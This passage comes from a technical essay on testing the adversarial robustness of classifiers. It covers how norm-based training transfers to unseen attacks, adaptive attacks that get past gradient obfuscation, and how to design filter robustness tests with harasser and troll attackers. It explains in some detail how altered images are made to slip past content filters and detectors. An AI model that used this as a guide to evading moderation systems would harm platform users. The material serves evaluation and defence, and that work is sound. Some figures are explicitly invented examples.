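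The malware row fits the explanation well. AIMED moved programs in a different direction and much further, so hardening with PGD corrected the detector in places AIMED's programs never reached. Raising PGD's limit on the size of changes did not help, because its samples stopped moving further away once the limit reached 0.1.

The direction and size of the changes do not explain why botnet detection benefited more than text. In text, the unrealistic and realistic changes were almost equal in size, while on two of the botnet datasets the realistic changes were about four times as large. Dyrmishi and colleagues offer two other reasons. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training against one attack corrected the weakness that the other used. In text, TextFooler's realistic samples were spread over a wider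 region than DeepWordBug's unrealistic ones, with 72% more dispersion for positive film reviews. Unrealistic samples can match the average direction of realistic ones and still leave much of that region uncovered. Three domains are too few to determine how much each factor matters.

### From one norm to others

Image researchers have asked a similar question about norms. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet against one kind of attack and tested them against others. The six unseen attacks were changes limited by the L1 norm (the sum of all pixel changes), elastic warping, altered JPEG compression, fog, snow and a striped noise pattern. The attacker optimised each one to cause errors, for example by choosing the brightness of the snowflakes.

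Since some attacks are harder to resist than others, they scored each model relative to the best result that training against the attack itself had achieved, over six sizes of change:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of this model at size } k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the best specially trained model at size } k}$$

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Score, L-infinity | Score, L2 | Average score, six unseen attacks |
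|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, up to 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, up to 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, up to 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, up to 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Robustness carried over when the training limit was small. Training against L-infinity changes of up to 4 tripled the score on unseen attacks. Raising the limit beyond 8 made the model worse against all other attacks, though it kept improving against L-infinity attacks until the limit reached 16. A model trained with a limit of 32 resisted unseen attacks about as well as one trained with a limit of 1, and was 15 points less accurate on unaltered photographs. A leaderboard based only on L-infinity attacks would have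 ranked these two models far apart.

Kang and colleagues also found that testing only with small attacks can hide a failure to transfer. One model trained against L2 changes seemed to resist slight elastic warping, but its accuracy fell sharply when the warping increased.

An expanded version of the same 2019 paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and eight unseen attacks, including coloured polygons and wood-grain rings laid over the picture. A standard network's average accuracy under these attacks was 1.6%. L-infinity training raised it to 10.0% and L2 training to 13.9%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76.1% to about 55%. Accuracy varied widely between attacks; the L2-trained network classified 39.7% of pictures correctly under the JPEG attack but only 0.3% under the polygons.

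Some newer networks did better on the unseen attacks without any adversarial training. One of them, ConvNeXt-V2-large, scored 19.2%, although L-infinity changes of up to 4 reduced its accuracy to zero. The highest score by any model on the unseen attacks was only 27.7%. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to L-infinity changes and robustness to unseen attacks are correlated but distinct.

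### The attack that works best

An attacker chooses the method that works best, so an average over attacks may be a poor measure of security. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. As in the earlier study, they divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a network trained specifically against that attack, and multiplied by 100. They then took the average and the minimum over all 180 attacks.

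The best average score was 67.76, but the best minimum score was 3.30. Since no specially trained network can exceed 100% accuracy, a score of 3.30 means that the model classified at most 3.3% of the pictures correctly under some attack, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. None of the models had trained against all nine types of attack, and the attacks that moved pixels around were the hardest to resist. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which presents a framework for automated testing, also reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading models.

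Training against more norms raised the average score only a little. With extra data, a model trained against three norms scored 67.76, and one trained against L2 alone scored 65.44. More synthetic training images raised the average but not the minimum. Longer training raised the average but lowered the minimum, because the model became weaker against elastic warping.

### Training against several attacks at once

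Improving robustness to one kind of attack can reduce robustness to another, which complicates the obvious remedy of training on every kind the defender can think of. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) shows this for small pixel changes (L-infinity attacks) and colour changes on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. One existing method of joint training, RAMP, achieved 25.5% accuracy against L-infinity attacks but 2.9% against a recolouring attack. Another, MNG, achieved 4.7% and 30.3% respectively.

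Their explanation uses the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the image. For small changes, an attacker limited to an L2 distance of $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, so a robust model needs a short gradient. To resist recolouring, the gradient must be at right angles to every direction in which colours can change. But the model also has to respond to whatever separates the classes. Suppose that this requires the gradient to have at least a certain product $C$ with a useful direction $u$. The shortest gradient that meets this requirement has length

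$$\frac{C}{\|u\|_2} \quad \text{without the colour condition, and} \quad \frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u, V)} \quad \text{with it}$$

where $V$ contains the colour directions and $\mathrm{dist}(u, V)$ is the length of the part of $u$ that lies outside them. If colour helps to identify the object, that part is shorter than $u$ itself. With $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and colour along the first axis, the lengths are $C$ and $1.25C$. A model that ignores colour has to rely more heavily on the remaining evidence, which makes it 25% more sensitive to small pixel changes.

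The argument holds only for small changes and assumes that colour is useful but not the only clue. It also implies that using different parts of the network for different attacks could help. TaFD predicts the type of attack from whether the picture's fine detail or its broad areas of colour look unusual, then sends the picture to filters trained for that type. It achieved 13.6% accuracy against L-infinity attacks and 37.4% against recolouring. These results are more balanced than those of the other two methods, but an attacker who can choose between the two attacks still succeeds on at least 86% of pictures. TaFD was trained on both kinds of attack, so these figures do not measure how well it would handle a new kind.

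### The norm ball as a stepping stone

Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped a solution to the toy problem of norm balls would generalise to other problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought this had not happened. The best defences were trained directly to score well inside the ball and did not seem to work elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier was already known to fail against small changes measured in other norms, and it failed completely when the background changed.

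Goodfellow, a co-author, added in a footnote that basic research on small perturbations may still help security later.

Nobody has solved the toy problem, and the best CIFAR10 models still fail on about a quarter of pictures inside the ball. One could also reply, then, that the hope concerned a full solution, and no one knows what that would do outside the ball. But the results of Kang and colleagues are evidence against this reply. If progress inside the ball led towards general robustness, the two should keep rising together, and in their experiments they stopped doing so well before the toy problem was solved. The modest gains on unseen attacks support a weaker hope, that some norm-ball training is better than none for a defender who can accept lower ordinary accuracy.

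The methods developed for norm balls have spread much further than the robust models. All the attacks of Kaufmann and colleagues use projected gradient descent, but on the settings of a visual effect instead of the pixels:

$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

For snow, $A$ draws the flakes and $\delta$ controls their brightness. The norm limits the strength of the snow, but the change to the pixels can still be large. FENCE similarly follows the gradient, then adjusts the related features so that the traffic remains possible. Adversarial training is also a general method, and it made the malware detector much more robust once the training samples came from AIMED.

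The checks that exposed weak evaluations also apply in every tier. A tester can design an attack for the particular defence, as Boreiko and colleagues did for perplexity filters, or check whether a stronger attacker does worse than a weaker one.

Advice about how to build models has transferred less reliably. Larger networks tend to do better inside the norm ball, but when Dai and colleagues trained four sizes of one design against a perceptual distance, the two smaller networks generally did better across attacks than the two larger ones. Kaufmann and colleagues found the opposite among networks without adversarial training, where unseen-attack accuracy rose from 9.8% to 19.1% as one design grew from 29 million to 198 million parameters.

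### When a cheaper test is good enough

An easy-to-run test can show that a model is weak if the inputs it finds are valid in the real attacker's tier. If invisible changes get half of all photographs past a filter, a harasser with the same access to the filter can do at least as well, because invisible changes also preserve the content. An altered list of malware features meets this condition only if someone can turn it into a working program.

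An easier test shows that a model is robust to the real attacker only if its action space contains everything that attacker could submit and the tester has a proof or an exhaustive search. A failed attack isn't enough, because it may only have been a poor one. The test can also underestimate robustness, as it does for a malware detector that fails mainly on feature lists that no real program could have.

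In an intermediate case, a defender may want to use a fast attack to supply training samples or compare two models. Its results then only have to predict those of realistic attacks, which a small pilot can check. The defender hardens one model with samples from the fast attack, leaves another unchanged, and runs a realistic attack on both. With 400 inputs, the margin of error for each model's accuracy is at most about five percentage points, small enough to detect a difference like the one between 76% and 95%. Running AIMED on that many inputs would take roughly five hours per model.

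If the easily generated samples make no difference in the pilot, Dyrmishi and colleagues advise against making more of them, since adding more did not help for either text or malware. If the samples do help, the defender should repeat the pilot whenever attackers change their method, because training on the same samples may not protect the model against a different realistic attack.

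## Designing and reporting a robustness test

A social network's image filter faces several kinds of attacker, and no single test can measure how well it resists all of them. Before running any attacks, the testers should write down the rules for each attacker, for example for the harasser and the troll:

| | Harasser | Troll |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get one photograph past the filter | Get any prohibited picture past the filter |
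| Tier | Content-preserving | Content-constrained |
| Starting point | Testers draw it at random | Attacker chooses or creates it |
| Knowledge | Whether each upload appears on the site | The same |
| Limit on tries | Three blocked uploads per account | The same |
| Valid if | Judges can pick out the person from similar faces | Judges agree that the picture breaks the site's rules |
| Main result | Share of photographs that get through | Accounts and hours used before the first success |

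The testers can take the harasser's photographs from pictures users have reported. They should include some the filter originally missed, because a sample of only the pictures it caught would make the filter look better than it is. The people playing the troll need a large collection of prohibited pictures and permission to add to it.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classify attacks on predictive models by four criteria:

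- the stage of learning at which the attack takes place
- the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt the service, cause wrong predictions or extract private information
- what the attacker controls, such as the training data, the model or the inputs
- what the attacker knows about the system

The four criteria in the NIST scheme do not distinguish the harasser from the troll. Both want wrong predictions from a finished model and control its input, and neither knows the model's internals. None of the criteria covers what the submitted picture must show or who chooses the starting point, so a tester who follows the scheme has to add the tier.

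### Attacks that adapt to the defence

An adaptive attack is one the tester designs against a particular defence, knowing how it works. Suppose the network compresses every upload before classifying it, to remove faint noise. Compression rounds numbers off, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the filter's score, and the gradient doesn't show the tester which way to change the pixel. An ordinary gradient attack therefore fails, and the filter looks robust. An adaptive tester uses the real compression to compute the score but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this technique got past several defences that had worked only by hiding the gradient.

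If the network also runs a detector for altered pictures, the attack has to beat both programs at once. Let $s_f$ be the filter's score and $s_d$ the detector's, and suppose that each program blocks any picture that scores above zero. From the allowed changes $A(x_0)$, the tester looks for

$$\min_{x \in A(x_0)} \max\{s_f(x),\, s_d(x)\}$$

A result below zero means that one picture gets past both.

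The harasser in the table could not run this attack, because it requires the model's internals. It is still worth running, since internals can leak and the result shows how much of the filter's protection depends on keeping them secret. The testers should report its results separately from those of the test limited to what the harasser could do.

Many developers have skipped this work, which helps explain the 18 defences broken by mid-2018. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 relied on hidden gradients, and a later re-evaluation broke all 13 defences it examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. That is the latest large re-evaluation the paper describes. More recent work has tended to examine defences one at a time. For example, *Keep It Real* (2025) cites a February 2025 re-evaluation of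 a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Adversarial training has held up better, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it scales poorly to large models.

Even the right attack is too weak if the tester stops it early. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained an ImageNet classifier to produce similar internal scores for a photograph and its attacked version. They allowed changes of up to 16 out of 255 and ran attacks of up to ten steps, each aiming for a particular wrong label. Under these attacks, the defended network classified 27.9% of the photographs correctly, compared with 0.7% for an undefended one.

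Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran projected gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps against the released version of this defence, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Adversarial logit pairing had made the loss bumpier around each photograph, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it. Kannan and colleagues, who proposed the defence, acknowledged the result but said their figures came from different, unreleased models. Testers can guard against stopping an attack too early by adding steps and restarts until the score stops falling.

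### Hardness inversion

A hardness inversion, where a defence scores better against a strictly stronger attacker, sometimes reveals that an attack is weak. Gilmer and colleagues cite a paper that reported higher accuracy against attackers who would accept any wrong label than against attackers who needed a particular one.

The tiers allow the same check. Suppose that testers take 200 photographs that the filter blocks when unaltered, and attack each of them under two rules, with full knowledge of the filter. The numbers in this example are invented:

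| Attack | Photographs that got through | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible changes, found with gradients | 76 | 62% |
| Content-preserving changes, 50 random crops, borders and colour shifts | 38 | 81% |
| Either of the two | 94 | 53% |

An attacker who may make any content-preserving change may also make an invisible one, so the true accuracy in the content-preserving tier is at most 62%. The measured 81% is too high because testing with random crops and borders missed many changes that would have caused errors.

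The testers can improve the estimate immediately by counting a photograph as vulnerable if either attack succeeded on it. Both attacks succeeded on 20 photographs, so $76 + 38 - 20 = 94$ are vulnerable and accuracy is 53%. The testers should then strengthen the visible attack, for example by optimising the crop and colours instead of choosing them at random. If the stronger attack brought the total to 130 photographs, accuracy would fall to 35%.

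The comparison is fair only if both attackers have the same photographs and the same knowledge, and the stronger one has at least as many tries. If the attackers are tested on different samples of photographs, the weaker one might do slightly better by chance.

Lower accuracy against attackers who know more about a network does not prove that the attacks were strong. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy against attackers who knew everything about their network and 46.7% against attackers who knew nothing about it, but a longer attack on the released models reduced accuracy to almost zero.

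### Having people check the pictures

The harasser gains nothing from a picture that passes the filter but no longer shows a recognisable person. If judges cannot recognise the person in 20 of the 94 photographs that got through, the testers have confirmed 74 working attacks, or 37% of the sample. They should resume the search on the other 20 instead of counting them as blocked, because a different alteration might still work.

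Invalid pictures can also make a filter look stronger than it is. Suppose a test produces 1,000 random alterations, 400 of which ruin the picture. The filter blocks all 400 ruined pictures and 500 of the 600 usable ones. The attack seems to succeed 10% of the time, but the rate among usable pictures is 17%. Judges have to look at a sample of the blocked pictures, as well as those that got through, to discover this.

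Fazlija and colleagues warn about two further kinds of false success. If the model already misclassified the original, the attack gets credit for an error it did not cause. If two labels both fit the original, the attack may only have switched the model from one correct answer to the other. Their definition excludes both cases, which makes sense for comparing attacks. But a harasser benefits from every miss, whatever caused it, so a security test should count the originals that the filter missed separately and then include them in the total. If the filter misses 5% of unaltered photographs and the attack gets 37% of the others through, the harasser succeeds with

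$$5\% + 0.95 \times 37\% \approx 40\%$$

of photographs.

Each picture needs several judges. If each judge is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time and a majority of five 99%. In practice, judges find the same pictures difficult, such as a blurred face, so adding judges improves accuracy by less than this, and the testers should report how often the judges disagreed.

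The raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Two judges who each call 90% of the pictures valid without looking at them will agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Here, an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

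### No successes in n trials

Suppose that the filter blocks all 600 altered pictures in a test. The 95% confidence limit of $3/n$, applied earlier to 1,500 failed jailbreaks, comes from finding the chance of success $p$ at which $n$ independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 600 pictures this is 0.5%. If people upload 100,000 such pictures a year, as many as 500 could get through, even though none did in the test.

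The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the testers made 30 versions of each of 20 photographs, and all versions of a photograph tend to pass or fail together, they have effectively run about 20 trials. The upper limit is then around 14%.

It also applies only to the procedure that produced the pictures. Suppose all 600 had new borders or crops. A harasser who finds that these fail may try a mirror image next, which may work every time if the filter cannot handle mirror images. The 600 trials give no information about mirror images, and neither would another 6,000 borders and crops. An adaptive attacker changes methods after a failure, so there is no fixed $p$ for the test to estimate.

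A developer can also get a perfect score by repairing the filter after each failure and retesting it on the same pictures. The filter will eventually block all of them, but this shows only that the repairs worked on those pictures. A new estimate of robustness requires new pictures and, preferably, testers who have not seen the repairs.

Random trials measure probabilistic robustness, the probability that a model stays correct after a random change to its input. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this in 229 trained models with robustness to the worst change an attack could find. Adversarial training usually improved both but reduced ordinary accuracy. Training aimed at random changes preserved more ordinary accuracy but gave less protection in the worst case.

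### When a defence pays for its lost accuracy

The earlier break-even calculation assumed that every attack fools the ordinary model. If that model resists some attacks, the defence deserves credit only for the robust accuracy it adds. Let $z$ be the ordinary accuracy that the defence gives up, $g$ the robust accuracy that it gains and $p$ the share of cases in which an attacker is present. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models do equally well when $(1-p)\,z = p\,g$, which gives a break-even share of

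$$p^* = \frac{z}{z+g}$$

If a defence lowers a filter's accuracy by 2 percentage points on ordinary pictures and raises it by 18 points on attacks, it raises overall accuracy when attacks make up more than 10% of uploads.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph from Kannan and colleagues that makes this comparison for logit pairing. The defence beats the undefended network only if attackers of the specified kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. The reported gain under attack was $27.9 - 0.7 = 27.2$ points. With that gain, a threshold of 7.1% corresponds to a loss of about 2.1 points on ordinary photographs:

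$$\frac{2.08}{2.08 + 27.2} \approx 0.071$$

The threshold is only as reliable as the attack used to measure $g$. If a better attack reduced the gain to 2 points, the threshold would rise to 51%. Engstrom and colleagues found that the released defended network and the undefended one both had roughly 0% accuracy at the same limit. With practically no gain, hardly any share of attacks could justify a loss of ordinary accuracy.

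Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on a graph of accuracy against robustness, where a defence is clearly inferior if another beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. This rules out some defences but doesn't choose among the rest. In the comparison by Kannan and colleagues, a version of ordinary adversarial training was more accurate than logit pairing on unaltered photographs and more robust than the undefended network, so neither alternative beat it on both measures. But it wasn't the best choice at any value of $p$. As $p$ rises, each model's overall accuracy changes linearly from its ordinary accuracy to its robust accuracy, and this model's line was always below at least one of the other two.

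Testers should report each model's ordinary and robust accuracy, because a small drop under attack may only reflect a low starting point. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) compared two models that answer questions about pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack. A buyer couldn't tell from the size of the drop alone which model would give more correct answers.

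### Goodfellow's dissent

Few defenders know $p$, and the researchers who proposed the 2018 taxonomy disagreed about what to assume when it is unknown. Most held that a defence should be presumed to make the system less secure if it increases ordinary test error. They argued that when attackers' goals and limits are unknown, a classifier that errs on a larger part of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. Anyone who proposes a defence that increases test error should explain why the increase is acceptable.

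Goodfellow, in a passage under his own name, replied that the number of errors among possible inputs is usually irrelevant. For security, it matters more whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them and whether other models share them. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces one altered image for each original. These images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but nearly all of them fool an undefended model, and anyone who knows the method can produce them.

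Two invented filters illustrate the disagreement. Filter A misses 2% of prohibited pictures, with no obvious pattern. Filter B misses only 1%, but it also passes any picture with a red stripe across the top. If the test set contains no striped pictures, B has the lower test error. But once one troll discovers the stripe, every troll can use it to get any picture past B. To get past A, trolls have to keep finding new pictures that it misses.

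Goodfellow's account better explains why some errors are so useful to attackers, but the majority's rule is still a sensible default because it makes the defender prove that the gain is real. Logit pairing, for example, lowered ordinary accuracy, and its robustness gain vanished when the released models faced a longer attack. Goodfellow wanted defenders to estimate how often attackers will be present instead of assuming never, which is too optimistic, or always, which is too pessimistic.

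Besides ordinary error, a test can measure what matters to both the attacker and the defender. Testers can record the time and resources the first success took, then try the same trick on other pictures and other filters. An invented report might read: "The first picture got through after 40 minutes, 11 uploads and three banned accounts. The same border then worked on 60 of 100 other pictures, and on 5 of 100 with a competitor's filter." The 60% repeat rate is the most worrying figure, because every later attack will take much less effort than the first.

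### Testing the whole system

If the harasser gets past the classifier, the network may still stop the harassment by banning accounts, letting users report pictures and having moderators remove them. The testers have to attack the whole system to find out how much protection these measures add.

Bans are simple to analyse. If each altered upload has an independent 10% chance of getting through, and the network bans an account after three blocked uploads, a harasser with one account succeeds with probability

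$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

With ten accounts, the harasser gets 30 tries and has a 96% chance of succeeding. How well the ban works therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. Testers should try to register again after a ban and report how much time and money it took.

The effect of human review is harder to predict. Suppose that 27% of harassers get a photograph past the filter and that moderators remove 80% of harassing photographs within an hour. If the two defences failed independently, about 5% of harassers would keep a photograph online for more than an hour. But the failures may be related, because an alteration that confuses the filter may also make viewers slower to recognise the photograph and report it. The testers can measure the combined effect by uploading pictures to a closed copy of the site, with users and moderators who behave as usual, and recording how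 long each picture stays up and how many people see it.

These defences also create new targets. A troll can report innocent pictures until the network bans the people who posted them, or send so many reports that moderators can't reach the real ones in time. The test should include false reports and count the innocent users who lose their accounts.

In other systems, the extra defence is a sensor, such as the depth sensor in some phones. It stops someone who holds up a flat picture, but not necessarily someone in a mask. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks or deepfakes. They also caution that combining several kinds of input does not automatically make a model more robust, because attackers can alter all of them at once. Testers therefore need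 to attack the sensors together. If one object fools the camera and another fools the depth sensor, they still have to find out whether any single object can fool both.
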